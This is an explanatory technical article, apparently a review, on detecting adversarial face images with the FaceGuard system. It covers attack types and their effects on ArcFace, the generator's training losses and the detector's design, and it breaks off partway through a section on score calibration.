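# Detecting adversarial face images with a learned detector and localising the perturbed regions

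## Face matching, adversarial faces and the available defences

Face recognition systems compare photographs of faces to identify people or to check that they are who they claim to be. Phones use them for unlocking, payment services for approving transactions, and border agencies for checking travellers. Modern systems use deep neural networks. An attacker can make these networks fail to recognise a face, or mistake it for someone else's, by changing the photo's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such a photo an adversarial face.

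One defence places a detector network in front of the recognition network. The detector gives each incoming photo a score between 0 (real) and 1 (adversarial), and another network can then estimate which regions were altered and try to repair them. *FaceGuard* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2020) combines these parts in one system. The main difficulty is that attackers can choose a method of altering faces that was not in the detector's training data, and a detector that has learned to recognise known methods may well miss it.

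### How a face matcher compares two photos

Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, distinguish identification, which compares one face with many stored ones, from verification, which checks whether two images show the same person. Most experiments on adversarial faces concern verification. The photo submitted for checking is called the probe, and the stored photo is the enrolled image. Software first finds the face in each photo, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. A network called the face matcher then compares the two faces.

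A face matcher does not compare pixels with pixels, since two photos of one person in different light may share hardly any pixel values. It converts each image into a list of numbers, an embedding, and its training pushes photos of the same person towards similar lists. The matcher that Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin introduced in *FaceNet* (2015) uses 128 numbers per face. The one from Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, uses 512. A common way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity:

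$$s(x,y)=\frac{F(x)\cdot F(y)}{\lVert F(x)\rVert\,\lVert F(y)\rVert}$$

Here $F(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$, and the double bars denote vector length. The value $s$ is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

During training, ArcFace adds a penalty to the angle between a face's embedding and the centre of its own identity, which pulls the embeddings of one person's photos closer together. Deng and colleagues measured the effect on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test set of 13,233 web photos of 5,749 people. With one version of the network, a photo's embedding lay on average about 28 degrees from the centre of that person's embeddings, while the nearest other person's centre was about 67 degrees away.

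Somewhere between "close" and "far" the operator has to draw a line, the match threshold. The usual method starts from the errors that the operator will tolerate. The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of different-person pairs that the matcher wrongly accepts. For FaceGuard, Deb and colleagues computed ArcFace's similarity for all possible pairs in LFW and found that a match threshold of 0.36 let through 0.1% of the different-person pairs. In angles, 0.36 is about 69 degrees. With the threshold $t$ fixed, the true accept rate (TAR) measures how well the matcher serves the people it should recognise:

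$$\mathrm{TAR}(t)=\frac{\text{same-person pairs with } s>t}{\text{all same-person pairs}}$$

ArcFace reaches a TAR of 99.82% at 0.1% FAR on unaltered LFW photos. That FAR is fairly strict for one-to-one checks, but a probe compared with one photo of each of the other 5,748 people in LFW would falsely match about six of them on average.

The ArcFace match threshold of 0.36 can vary between set-ups. *AdvFaces* (Deb, Zhang and Jain, 2019) also used ArcFace, LFW and an FAR of 0.1%, but reported a threshold of 0.28. Neither paper explains the difference, which could come from differently trained copies of the network or different preparation of the images. A similarity of 0.30 would therefore count as a match in one set-up but not in the other, which is a good reason to compare systems by TAR at a fixed FAR rather than by raw similarity.

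### What makes a face adversarial

An image is a grid of numbers, so one can add another grid of the same size to it. Write $x$ for a real face and $\delta$ for the change, or perturbation. The adversarial face is

$$x_{adv}=x+\delta$$

and it has to satisfy two conditions at once. The matcher must err on $x_{adv}$, and $\delta$ must be small enough that people see little or no difference from $x$. Researchers usually express the second condition as a limit on a norm $\lVert\delta\rVert_p$. Different values of $p$ measure size differently: the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, while the $L_2$ norm adds up the squares of all the changes and takes the root.

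Attackers can exploit either of the matcher's two kinds of error. In an obfuscation attack, sometimes called dodging, the altered photo no longer matches the person's own enrolled image because the similarity of a same-person pair falls below $t$. In an impersonation attack, the altered photo matches somebody else because the similarity of a different-person pair rises above $t$. Impersonation is harder because the attacker has to move the embedding close to a particular target, whereas an obfuscator can move it in any direction away from the person's enrolled embedding. Deb and colleagues' AdvFaces experiments support this, with attacks on ArcFace succeeding in 64.53% of comparisons for obfuscation and 24.30% for impersonation. FaceGuard addresses only obfuscation, so its results don't show how well the same defence would work against impersonation.

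Attackers also differ in how much they know about the matcher. Some attacks are white-box, meaning they require full access to its internal parameters. Black-box attackers lack that access but can often succeed anyway, because a perturbation computed to fool one network frequently transfers to another. The 64.53% above is an example of transfer, since the AdvFaces network was trained against FaceNet and never used ArcFace.

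All of this concerns digital attacks, in which the attacker edits the image file. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers physical attacks, in which the attacker wears printed glasses, a sticker or a hat, or has light projected onto their face, before the camera takes the picture. A faint change spread over a whole image is hard to print and photograph accurately, so physical attackers limit the change to a patch or pattern on or around the face, which is often quite visible.

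Digital attackers need a way to get their file into the system, and registration offers one. Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2018) point out in *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces* that a person who submits a photo for an identity document could submit an adversarial one and avoid recognition for a long time. However, the operator can take as long as it likes to examine a submitted photo, which it can't do with images from a live camera at a gate.

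### Six attacks and their effect on ArcFace

The FaceGuard tests use six attacks, and they differ a good deal in what they do to a face.

Three of the attacks compute small changes from gradients. The attacker uses the gradient to work out, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would increase the network's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), changes the image in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), from Madry and colleagues' *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), recomputes the gradient and repeats the step several times. Both change pixels across the entire image, including the background. *DeepFool*, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), approximates the smallest change that alters the network's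 classification. All three come from general image classification, and the FaceGuard team adapted their objectives to face matching.

AdvFaces and SemanticAdv use generative networks and focus on features that carry identity. Deb and colleagues found that AdvFaces mostly alters the eyebrows, eyeballs and nose, which they interpret as a sign that matchers rely heavily on those regions. SemanticAdv (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) edits one visible attribute of the person at a time. The FaceGuard paper groups it with AdvFaces as an attack on the eyes, nose and mouth, but SemanticAdv covers a broader set of 17 attributes, which mainly concern facial expression and hair colour.

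GFLM, the attack of Dabouei and colleagues, warps the face instead of adding noise. It shifts and stretches whole groups of landmarks, such as those of the mouth or the left eye, so that the proportions change slightly while the skin texture stays clean. One can still write the result as $x+\delta$, since any two images have a difference, but $\delta$ describes the warp poorly.

For each attack, Deb and colleagues altered the probe image in 484,514 same-person pairs from LFW, left the enrolled image unchanged, and measured ArcFace's TAR at 0.1% FAR. They also measured how closely the altered probes resembled the originals.

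| Attack | Where it alters the face | TAR (%) | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nowhere | 99.82 | 1.00 |
| SemanticAdv | one visible attribute, e.g. expression or hair colour | 70.05 | 0.71 |
| GFLM | geometry of the facial features | 68.03 | 0.55 |
| DeepFool | small gradient-based pixel changes | 36.18 | 0.91 |
| FGSM | every pixel | 26.23 | 0.83 |
| PGD | every pixel | 4.91 | 0.89 |
| AdvFaces | eyebrows, eyes, nose | 0.17 | 0.89 |

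The last column gives the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images $x$ and $y$ by their brightness and their pattern:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

The $\mu$ terms are the mean pixel values, the $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. The first fraction compares average brightness, and the second compares structure, meaning whether light and dark fall in the same places in both images. Identical images score 1. SSIM matches human judgement better than a plain average of pixel errors, but it still compares images position by position, so a warp that moves a nose by a few pixels lowers the score even if the photo looks natural to a viewer. GFLM's score of 0.55 therefore probably overstates how suspicious its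 faces look. SemanticAdv raises a different problem, because a viewer would notice the changed hair colour but have no reason to find it suspicious.

AdvFaces is the most damaging attack in the table by a wide margin. ArcFace accepts only 0.17% of same-person pairs under this attack, even though the altered images have a similarity of 0.89 to the original photos. In the earlier AdvFaces experiments, ArcFace still accepted about 35%, probably because that attack was trained against FaceNet and then transferred, whereas the FaceGuard team built its test set to evade ArcFace itself. The 0.17% therefore applies to an attacker with access to ArcFace or a close copy. Attack strength also differed between the two sets of experiments. FGSM and PGD images had SSIM values below 0.3 in the AdvFaces experiments and above 0.8 in the FaceGuard ones, and the order of the attacks could change under other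 settings. Regardless of these details, an undefended matcher is highly vulnerable. Averaged over the six attacks, ArcFace's TAR falls to 34.27%.

### Retraining, detecting, purifying

A defender has broadly three options: make the matcher harder to fool, detect altered photos before they reach it, or remove the alterations from the photos.

The first of these usually takes the form of adversarial training. The developer trains the network on attacked images, choosing the attacks to be as harmful as possible:

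$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part searches a set $\Delta$ of permitted perturbations for the one that produces the largest error $\ell$ on image $x$ with correct label $y$. The outer part adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce that error. This method has been among the most effective defences known on small image sets. However, it lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which are nearly all of the images a face matcher receives.

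Deb and colleagues showed that adversarial training made FaceNet less accurate on real faces. They trained two copies on the same half-million photos, one in the standard way and one adversarially with FGSM, and tested both on LFW. Accuracy fell from 99.13% with standard training to 98.27% with adversarial training, which doubled the error rate from 0.87% to 1.73%. They tested only one matcher and one training attack, so the exact size of the drop should not carry much weight.

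A larger comparison in the same paper shows the same pattern more strongly. Across four published retraining methods applied to ArcFace, TAR on real pairs dropped from 99.82% to between 87.61% and 96.89%. Under attack, the retrained matchers accepted only 11.23% to 17.97% of same-person pairs, which is worse than the 34.27% for ArcFace with no defence. Retraining may still work for faces, since the people running the comparison were proposing a rival method, and the four baselines came from work on classifying digits and everyday objects, where the set of classes is fixed. But *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust image classifiers with ordinary ones of matching architecture, still finds a substantial loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, the robust models score between 50% and 84% on clean images, against 93.58% for the reference model. For face matchers, *StyleAT* (2026) fine-tunes existing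 networks with separate training branches for clean and attacked images, to balance accuracy on clean images with robustness to attack.

Detection uses a separate classifier to estimate whether each probe is real or adversarial before it reaches the matcher. The matcher itself is unchanged, so it remains as accurate as before on the real faces that pass, and the only harm comes from false alarms, where the detector wrongly flags a real face. The detector may overfit to the attacks in its training set, as FaceGuard found when a classifier trained on FGSM images failed on PGD images. Detection by itself also gives only a warning. The operator can reject the photo or ask a person to review it, but still does not know whether the face belongs to the person enrolled.

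Purification tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the matcher. A purifier working on its own processes every photo, although most contain nothing to remove. In the FaceGuard comparison, five earlier purifiers raised ArcFace's TAR under attack to between 38.32% and 61.44%, but lowered its TAR on real pairs to between 93.71% and 97.54%. At the lower end, the matcher rejects about one legitimate comparison in sixteen. Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which cover the perturbation with random noise and then reconstruct the image. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Divide and Conquer* that adding the same amount of noise everywhere also damages the pixels that were fine, so they vary the amount across the image.

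### The FaceGuard pipeline

If purifying real faces does harm, it makes sense to purify only the photos that look adversarial. FaceGuard does this. A probe $x$ goes first to the detector, which computes an adversarial score $D(x)$ between 0 and 1, and a detection threshold $\tau$ determines what reaches the matcher:

$$x_{\text{to matcher}}=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } D(x)\le\tau\\[2pt] x-Pur(x) & \text{if } D(x)>\tau\end{cases}$$

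$Pur(x)$ is the purifier's estimate of the perturbation. Either way, the matcher then compares the image with the enrolled one and uses the match threshold to decide whether their similarity is high enough for them to show the same person. The detection threshold is separate. It applies to the score of a single image, whoever is in it, and setting it means trading missed attacks against false alarms. A third network, the generator, supplies the adversarial faces for training, so the developers don't need a collection of ready-made attacks.

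With this arrangement, Deb and colleagues report a TAR of 99.81% on real pairs, almost the same as with no defence, because nearly all real faces bypass the purifier. Under the six attacks, TAR rises from 34.27% to 77.46%. This is much higher than with the other defences compared, but more than a fifth of the attacked same-person pairs still fail to match.

The design also reduces the harm from false positives. If the detector wrongly flags a real face, the system purifies the image instead of rejecting it, and the face may well still match. An adversarial face that the detector misses, however, goes to the matcher unchanged. The protection is therefore limited by how well the detector recognises attacks, including types it was not trained on.

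### Altered photos without an attacker

The person who alters a photo often has no malicious intent. Some people perturb their own photos before posting them so that recognition services cannot index their faces, which is technically an obfuscation attack. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the tools for this, from Fawkes (2020) and LowKey (2021) onwards. It reverses the usual terms, calling the owner of the photo the "protector" and the operator of the unwanted recognition service the "adversary".

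The tools are getting easier to use. FaceCloak, from *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026), uses one photo of a person to compute a mask that they can add to any other photo of themselves. Its developers tested it against ten recognition models. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) design patterns for the face itself, as protection against surveillance cameras.

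A detector receives only pixels, so its scores should not differ between a fugitive and a privacy-minded teenager who alter their photos with the same software. A high score is evidence that somebody altered the image, not that anybody meant harm. How suspicious a flagged photo is depends on where it was found. In a passport application, a flag at least justifies asking for another picture. In a collection scraped from social media, many of the flagged photos may come from people who simply did not want to be in it. Automatically purifying flagged photos would remove these people's protection, perhaps easily. Zhang and colleagues find that developers have tested most protective methods mainly against opponents who make little or no attempt to undo them.

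## How training attacks are generated

A detector has to learn from examples of both real and adversarial faces. Real faces are easy to find. Developers usually create adversarial ones by running a few known attacks on a large set of photos, then train the detector on the stored results. FaceGuard's generator instead makes new adversarial faces at every step of training, and the generator itself changes from step to step. Deb and colleagues expected a detector trained on these varied faces to also recognise attacks absent from its training.

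### Why not use stored attacks?

The perturbations in a stored collection are made with only a few methods, so they share patterns that a detector can overfit to. FGSM, for example, moves nearly every pixel value up or down by the same amount.

Deb and colleagues plotted the detector's training loss, a measure of how wrong its scores are. With stored attacks, the loss fell to a low level and stayed there, but with the full generator it swung widely between epochs 8 and 40 before settling (an epoch is one pass through the training images). The classifier that learned from FGSM images and then failed on PGD is better evidence of overfitting than the flat curve, because a detector that had learned something general would also produce a flat curve.

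A bigger collection helps only if the added attacks are different. Baytaş and Deb (2021), in *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, argue that strong iterative attacks such as PGD are often too similar. They push many images in similar directions and repeatedly cut the perturbations back to the permitted size, so many end up at that limit. Generating new PGD attacks throughout training would also be slow. In the AdvFaces experiments, Deb and colleagues needed 11.74 seconds per image for PGD and 0.01 seconds for a trained generator. At those speeds, one pass through half a million photos would take about 67 days with PGD and under an hour and a half with the generator.

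The FaceGuard team trained its method on photos from CASIA-WebFace, a collection of 494,414 photos of 10,575 people, after removing 84 people who also appear in LFW. The team calls the method self-supervised because nobody has to supply or label adversarial examples. The generator alters the photos, and the software labels the altered images automatically. The term is slightly generous because the detector still learns ordinary two-class classification from labelled images, and the generator depends on FaceNet, a matcher whose own training required photos sorted by person. *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term similarly for a system in which a slowly updated copy of the defence network supplies adversarial faces while the defence is still training.

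### Earlier work on generated attacks

The idea of learning from generated attacks comes from general image classification, where researchers used it to make the classifier itself harder to fool. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) replaces the hand-written attack in adversarial training with an attacker network that trains alongside the classifier. This method is called L2L, for "learning to learn", but the L2L in the FaceGuard comparison is a different method, from *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks* (Jang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019). The generator in the 2019 paper takes random noise as an additional input and builds each perturbation over several rounds, so it can produce many different attacks from one image. *NAG* (Mopuri, 2018) had already trained a perturbation generator with one objective for fooling a fixed classifier and another for diversity.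 FaceGuard's generator has the same two aims.

Some evidence suggests that varied training attacks help. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) trains classifiers on a distribution of perturbations around each image. In most tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos, this worked better than the 2018 version of L2L. The comparison is not very strong, because the researchers couldn't reproduce L2L's published results and had to train it with their own settings.

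*Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2018) uses a generator to produce extra training images and ordinary PGD to produce the attacks, although the FaceGuard paper lists it as training on attacks made by a generator. The extra images raised a classifier's accuracy under strong attack from 29.6% to 36.4% on CIFAR-10.

Unlike all of these, FaceGuard uses the generated attacks to train a separate detector and purifier and leaves the face matcher unchanged.

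### One training step

A step starts with 16 real faces, each aligned and resized to 160 × 160 pixels with three colour values per pixel. For each face $x$, the software draws a random vector $z$ of 128 numbers from a standard normal distribution. The generator $G$ takes both and outputs a perturbation the size of the image. Adding the two gives the adversarial face:

$$x_{adv}=x+G(x,z)$$

The generator's last layer keeps every perturbation value between −1 and 1. The software adds the perturbation to an image whose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and clips any result outside that range. A perturbation value of 1 is large enough to turn a black pixel white, a change of 255 grey levels in an ordinary image file. Negative values darken the pixel.

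FaceNet then computes embeddings for $x$ and $x_{adv}$, and a second network, the discriminator, assesses whether $x_{adv}$ looks like a real photo. Training combines four losses based on these results into one number and updates the generator to reduce it. The same step also trains the detector and the purifier on the new adversarial faces. Because each update changes the generator slightly, the detector trains on attacks that vary between steps as well as within each step, where $z$ produces the variation.

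FaceGuard's generator closely follows that of AdvFaces, which came from the same laboratory. Both generators have the same layers and train against FaceNet, and three of FaceGuard's four losses come from AdvFaces. FaceGuard adds the random vector and the fourth loss, which goes with it.

### The four losses

**Obfuscation.** The generator has to produce faces that the matcher no longer recognises. The obfuscation loss is the cosine similarity $s$ between the original and the altered face, averaged over the training faces:

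$$\mathcal L_{obf}=\mathbb E_x\big[s(x,x_{adv})\big]$$

A lower value means the perturbation has moved the embedding further from that of the original photo. The comparison uses only the original, so it needs no second picture of the person. Comparing against the original probably makes the task harder than a real attack, because a photo has a similarity of 1 to itself and usually less to another photo of the same person.

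**Perturbation size.** Large changes would defeat the matcher easily, but people would notice them and the detector would learn little from them. The second loss therefore charges for size:

$$\mathcal L_{pt}=\mathbb E_x\left[\max\big(\epsilon,\ \lVert G(x,z)\rVert_2\big)\right]$$

The loss is constant while the perturbation's $L_2$ size is below $\epsilon$, and rises one for one with that size above $\epsilon$. The generator therefore gains nothing by shrinking the perturbation further below $\epsilon$, and it can exceed $\epsilon$ at a penalty. The setting of 3.0 only makes sense as an $L_2$ size, because no pixel value can exceed 1, so a limit of 3.0 on each value would have no effect. Deb and colleagues nonetheless describe the loss as keeping perturbations between −ε and ε, which sounds like a limit on each pixel value.

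Every changed pixel uses up some of the allowance, so training favours the pixels that most affect the matcher. In the AdvFaces paper, Deb and colleagues say this is why the attack concentrates on the eyes, eyebrows and nose.

**Realism.** A small $L_2$ size does not guarantee that a change is inconspicuous. Three pixels that turn from black to white have an $L_2$ size of exactly 3.0, and they could be plainly visible as white specks. The discriminator, $Dsc$, guards against this. It estimates the probability that an image is unaltered, and its training uses the standard loss for generative adversarial networks (GANs):

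$$\mathcal L_{GAN}=\mathbb E_x[\log Dsc(x)]+\mathbb E_x[\log(1-Dsc(x_{adv}))]$$

The discriminator learns to maximise this sum by giving real faces high probabilities and altered ones low probabilities, while the generator learns to minimise it by producing altered faces that the discriminator scores as real. When the AdvFaces team removed this loss from its own generator, the images had visible artefacts. The discriminator is separate from the detector, and the generator is not trained to deceive the detector.

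**Diversity.** With only these three losses, the generator could ignore $z$ and give each face the same perturbation every time. This is a common failure of generative networks, known as mode collapse. FaceGuard's remedy comes from Yang, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*. For each face, the software draws two random vectors and compares the two resulting perturbations:

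$$R_{div}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\lVert G(x,z_1)-G(x,z_2)\rVert_1}{\lVert z_1-z_2\rVert_1}\right]$$

The $L_1$ norm sums the absolute differences. If the generator ignores $z$, the numerator is zero and so is $R_{div}$. Training should therefore increase $R_{div}$, so Yang and colleagues subtract it from the loss.

The FaceGuard paper is inconsistent about the sign of the diversity loss. The main text defines the loss as minus the ratio and then subtracts it from the generator's total loss. The two minus signs cancel, so training would make the perturbations more alike, which is the opposite of the stated purpose. Algorithm 1 in the supplement defines the loss the same way but adds it, which makes the perturbations more different. Algorithm 1 must be the intended version, and anyone implementing the main text's formula would need to change the sign.

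Giving diversity too little or too much weight can make a generator's outputs worse. When Yang and colleagues trained a network to turn labelled diagrams into photos without a diversity term, its outputs for one diagram were almost identical, with a diversity score of 0.01. Adding the term raised the score to 0.18 and lowered the Fréchet distance, which is smaller when the generated images as a group are more like real ones, from 85 to 57. A much higher weight raised the diversity score only to 0.20, while the distance rose to 191. An adversarial face generator could fail in the same way, by producing varied attacks that are too crude to be very useful for training the detector.

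With the corrected sign and FaceGuard's weights, the generator minimises

$$\mathcal L_G=\mathcal L_{GAN}+10\,\mathcal L_{obf}+1\,\mathcal L_{pt}-1\,R_{div}$$

with $\epsilon=3.0$. The team chose the weights by experiment, and those for obfuscation and size, like $\epsilon$, have the same values as in AdvFaces. One can read the weights as exchange rates. Lowering the cosine similarity by 0.1 is worth as much as one unit of $L_2$ size above the allowance, so a perturbation of size 4.0 can still pay off if it reduces the similarity by more than 0.1 compared with one of size 3.0 and the other two losses stay the same.

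### How visible is a perturbation of size 3.0?

An image of 160 × 160 pixels with three colours has 76,800 values. If the perturbation changes $n$ of them by the same amount $a$, its $L_2$ size is $a\sqrt n$. For a size of 3.0 spread evenly over the image,

$$a=\frac{3.0}{\sqrt{76{,}800}}\approx 0.0108$$

Multiplied by 255, this is about 2.8 grey levels per value. If the perturbation covers only 7,200 values, such as an 80 × 30 pixel strip around the eyes, $a$ is about 0.035, or 9 grey levels. The change can be about three times as strong at each point when it is concentrated on roughly a tenth of the image.

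These perturbations are faint by the field's standards. The FaceGuard team adversarially trained FaceNet using FGSM, with changes of up to 8/256 of the full range for each value. Over an image of this size, that gives an $L_2$ norm of about 8.7.

The value of $\epsilon$ used to train FaceGuard is slightly uncertain. It is 3.0 in the main text and Algorithm 1, but 1.00 in the caption of one supplementary figure. The lower value would mean about 0.9 grey levels per value if spread evenly, or 3 around the eyes. Deb and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, which matters for reproducing the system because they also found that fainter perturbations are harder to detect.

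### How much the generator helps

Deb and colleagues measured the generator's contribution by training the detector in three ways and testing each version on LFW with the six attacks. The figures are accuracies on equal numbers of real and adversarial faces.

| Source of training attacks | Accuracy on AdvFaces (%) | Mean over six attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored examples of the six attacks | 91.72 | 97.12 ± 4.54 |
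| Generator without diversity loss | 95.42 | 98.23 ± 1.33 |
| Full generator | 99.84 | 99.81 ± 0.10 |

The detector in the top row was trained on the same six types of attack used in the test, but it did worse than the two that were trained on none of them. Adding the diversity loss to the generator reduced the mean error from 1.77% to 0.19%.

AdvFaces is so similar to FaceGuard's generator that it is hardly an unseen attack type, but it doesn't account for most of the improvement. Without AdvFaces, the three means are about 98.2%, 98.8% and 99.8%, so the full generator also helps with the other five attacks.

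Another experiment tested whether the attacks need to change during training. The team trained the generator to completion before training a detector on its output. This detector scored 52.01% on AdvFaces, barely better than guessing, compared with 99.84% when the two networks trained together. The finished generator still received random vectors, so random variation alone was not enough. Effective training seems to require the whole sequence of attacks that the generator produces as it learns. The score is surprisingly low given how similar the finished generator is to AdvFaces. The paper gives no results for this variant on the other five attacks.

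The ± figures show how much accuracy varies between attacks, not how much it would vary if the team retrained each version. The 4.54 looks like a misprint. With a mean of 97.12% and a score of 91.72% on AdvFaces, the standard deviation could be at most about 4.47, even if four of the other attacks reached 100%.

The ablation is good evidence that this detector can learn more from varied, changing attacks than from stored copies of the test attacks. It does not show that a learned generator is necessary. *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (Wang, 2023) trains a detector without one, using real faces with artificial noise patterns.

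### Changes that the generator is unlikely to make

A perturbation can in principle turn any photo into any other, but the size loss penalises many kinds of change too heavily for the generator to use them. For example, if an attack shifts the lower edge of an eyebrow by one pixel, and the edge is 30 pixels long with a contrast of 100 grey levels between hair and skin, the shift changes 90 values by about 0.39 each. This gives an $L_2$ size of 3.7, which already exceeds the allowance, although a viewer would hardly notice the change. A warping attack such as GFLM moves many edges at once, so the generator is unlikely to produce similar perturbations. GFLM warps made up 44 of the 46 adversarial faces that FaceGuard missed on LFW, but there were 9,164 warps in total, so the detector caught nearly all of them despite this gap in its training.

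Changes of colour over a large area have an even larger $L_2$ size. If SemanticAdv makes the hair 50 grey levels lighter across a fifth of the image, the $L_2$ size is about 24, eight times the allowance. The discriminator also penalises conspicuous additions such as glasses and stickers.

Some newer attacks fit the additive model even less well. Kilany and Mahfouz describe ProjAttacker, which projects changing patterns of light onto a person's face, and Adv-CPG, which builds the adversarial features into a portrait as a generative model creates it. Such a portrait has no unaltered original, so there is no perturbation to subtract.

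Impersonation is missing because the obfuscation loss only pushes an embedding away from its starting point. For impersonation, Deb and colleagues trained a separate AdvFaces model with a loss that pulls the embedding towards that of a chosen target person, and raised $\epsilon$ to 8.0. FaceGuard's training could include such attacks too.

Other researchers have tried to widen the range of generated attacks. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, train a noise generator to protect a classifier against several categories of perturbation at once. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, go further and generate changes at several levels, from fine detail to the content of the image. They report better resistance to unforeseen attacks and better performance on clean images.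 Both methods strengthen the classifier itself. Content changes would be harder to use for training a detector of adversarial faces, because people smile, age and dye their hair, and a detector that learned to treat such differences as signs of an attack could raise false alarms on ordinary photos.

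## How the detector computes an adversarial score

FaceGuard's detector computes the adversarial score with a small, fairly conventional network. It differs from other detectors mainly in how Deb and colleagues trained it.

### Preparing the photo

The software first aligns the photo using five landmarks that a program called MTCNN marks on the face: the two eyes, the nose and the two corners of the mouth. The alignment can adjust only four values (an angle, a scale factor and two shifts), so it usually cannot match all ten landmark coordinates exactly. It preserves the proportions of the face, including any that an attacker has changed, so it does not remove a GFLM warp.

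Alignment may weaken perturbations that were added before it. When software rotates or shrinks an image, it computes each new pixel from several old ones, which blurs fine noise. FaceGuard's generator adds its perturbations after alignment, so the detector trains on perturbations that haven't been blurred. If an attacker alters a full-size photo before submitting it, the perturbations that reach the detector may be fainter, although the blurring could also make the attack less effective.

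Finally, the software resizes the photo to 160 × 160 pixels, subtracts 128 from each pixel value and divides by 128, so that the values run from −1 to just under 1.

### Six layers and one number

The image then passes through four convolutional layers. Each layer slides a set of filters across its input, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the 4 × 4 patch beneath it. A filter in the first layer has 48 weights, one for each of the three colours at each of the 16 positions. If neighbouring weights have opposite signs, the filter responds strongly to noise that alternates from pixel to pixel and hardly at all to smooth skin. Training sets the weights, so nobody has to specify in advance which patterns indicate an attack.

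The filters move two positions at a time, which halves the width and height at every layer. The sizes below assume the usual padding at the image edges.

| Stage | Output size | Area of the photo behind each value |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 160 × 160 × 3 | 1 × 1 pixel |
| Convolution 1 | 80 × 80 × 32 | 4 × 4 |
| Convolution 2 | 40 × 40 × 64 | 10 × 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 20 × 20 × 128 | 22 × 22 |
| Convolution 4 | 10 × 10 × 256 | 46 × 46 |
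| Fully connected 1 | 64 | whole photo |
| Fully connected 2 | 1 | whole photo |

Each value from the fourth layer depends on an area large enough to contain an eye and its eyebrow. The first fully connected layer combines all 25,600 values into 64 numbers, using separate weights for each position in the image. Alignment helps here because the weights for the left eye's position nearly always receive data from a left eye.

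The last layer combines the 64 numbers into one, $u$, which can be any positive or negative number. The FaceGuard paper does not name the function that converts $u$ into a score, but the standard choice is the sigmoid:

$$D(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

A $u$ of 0 gives a score of 0.5, while 3 gives about 0.95 and −3 about 0.05.

The whole network has about 2.3 million weights and needs roughly 170 million multiplications per photo. This is little computation, which is important because the detector has to run on every probe. The finished detector also needs no access to the matcher.

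### The training loss

The detector's loss is binary cross-entropy. Each training image has a label $y$, which is 1 for an adversarial face and 0 for a real one, and the loss for one image is

$$\ell=-y\ln D(x)-(1-y)\ln\big(1-D(x)\big)$$

Only one of the two terms contributes to the loss for each image, because the other is multiplied by zero. For an adversarial face, a confidently correct score of 0.95 gives a loss of $-\ln 0.95\approx 0.05$, while a confidently wrong score of 0.05 gives $-\ln 0.05\approx 3.00$, almost 60 times as much. An undecided score of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69.

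An image changes the network more when the loss has a steeper slope with respect to $u$. This slope equals $D(x)-y$. For an adversarial image ($y=1$), the slope is −0.05 if the detector scores it 0.95 and −0.95 if the detector scores it 0.05, so the second case pushes $u$ upwards 19 times as strongly. Training therefore concentrates on the images the detector gets wrong.

Averaged over real faces $x$ and adversarial faces $x_{adv}$, the standard loss is

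$$\mathcal L_D=-\mathbb E\big[\ln D(x_{adv})\big]-\mathbb E\big[\ln(1-D(x))\big]$$

The FaceGuard paper prints something else, both in the main text and in Algorithm 1:

$$\mathbb E\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\log(1-D(x_{adv}))\big]$$

This formula omits the usual minus signs. Adding them would not be enough, because minimising the result would push the scores of real faces towards 1, which means adversarial. Correcting the formula also requires swapping $x$ and $x_{adv}$.

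Minimising the expression as printed pushes scores in the right direction, but it corrects the worst errors least. A real face with a score of 0.95 is a serious error, yet its slope would be only 0.05, compared with 0.95 for a real face that is already well classified with a score of 0.05. Deb and colleagues call their loss binary cross-entropy, so their code probably uses the standard form, and anyone reimplementing the detector should too.

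### Why a score of 0.95 does not mean 95%

Under ideal conditions, cross-entropy does produce a probability. Let $a(x)$ and $r(x)$ be the relative frequencies of an image $x$ among the adversarial and the real training images. When the two groups are the same size, the average loss at $x$ is proportional to $-a\ln D-r\ln(1-D)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best possible score:

$$D^*(x)=\frac{a(x)}{a(x)+r(x)}$$

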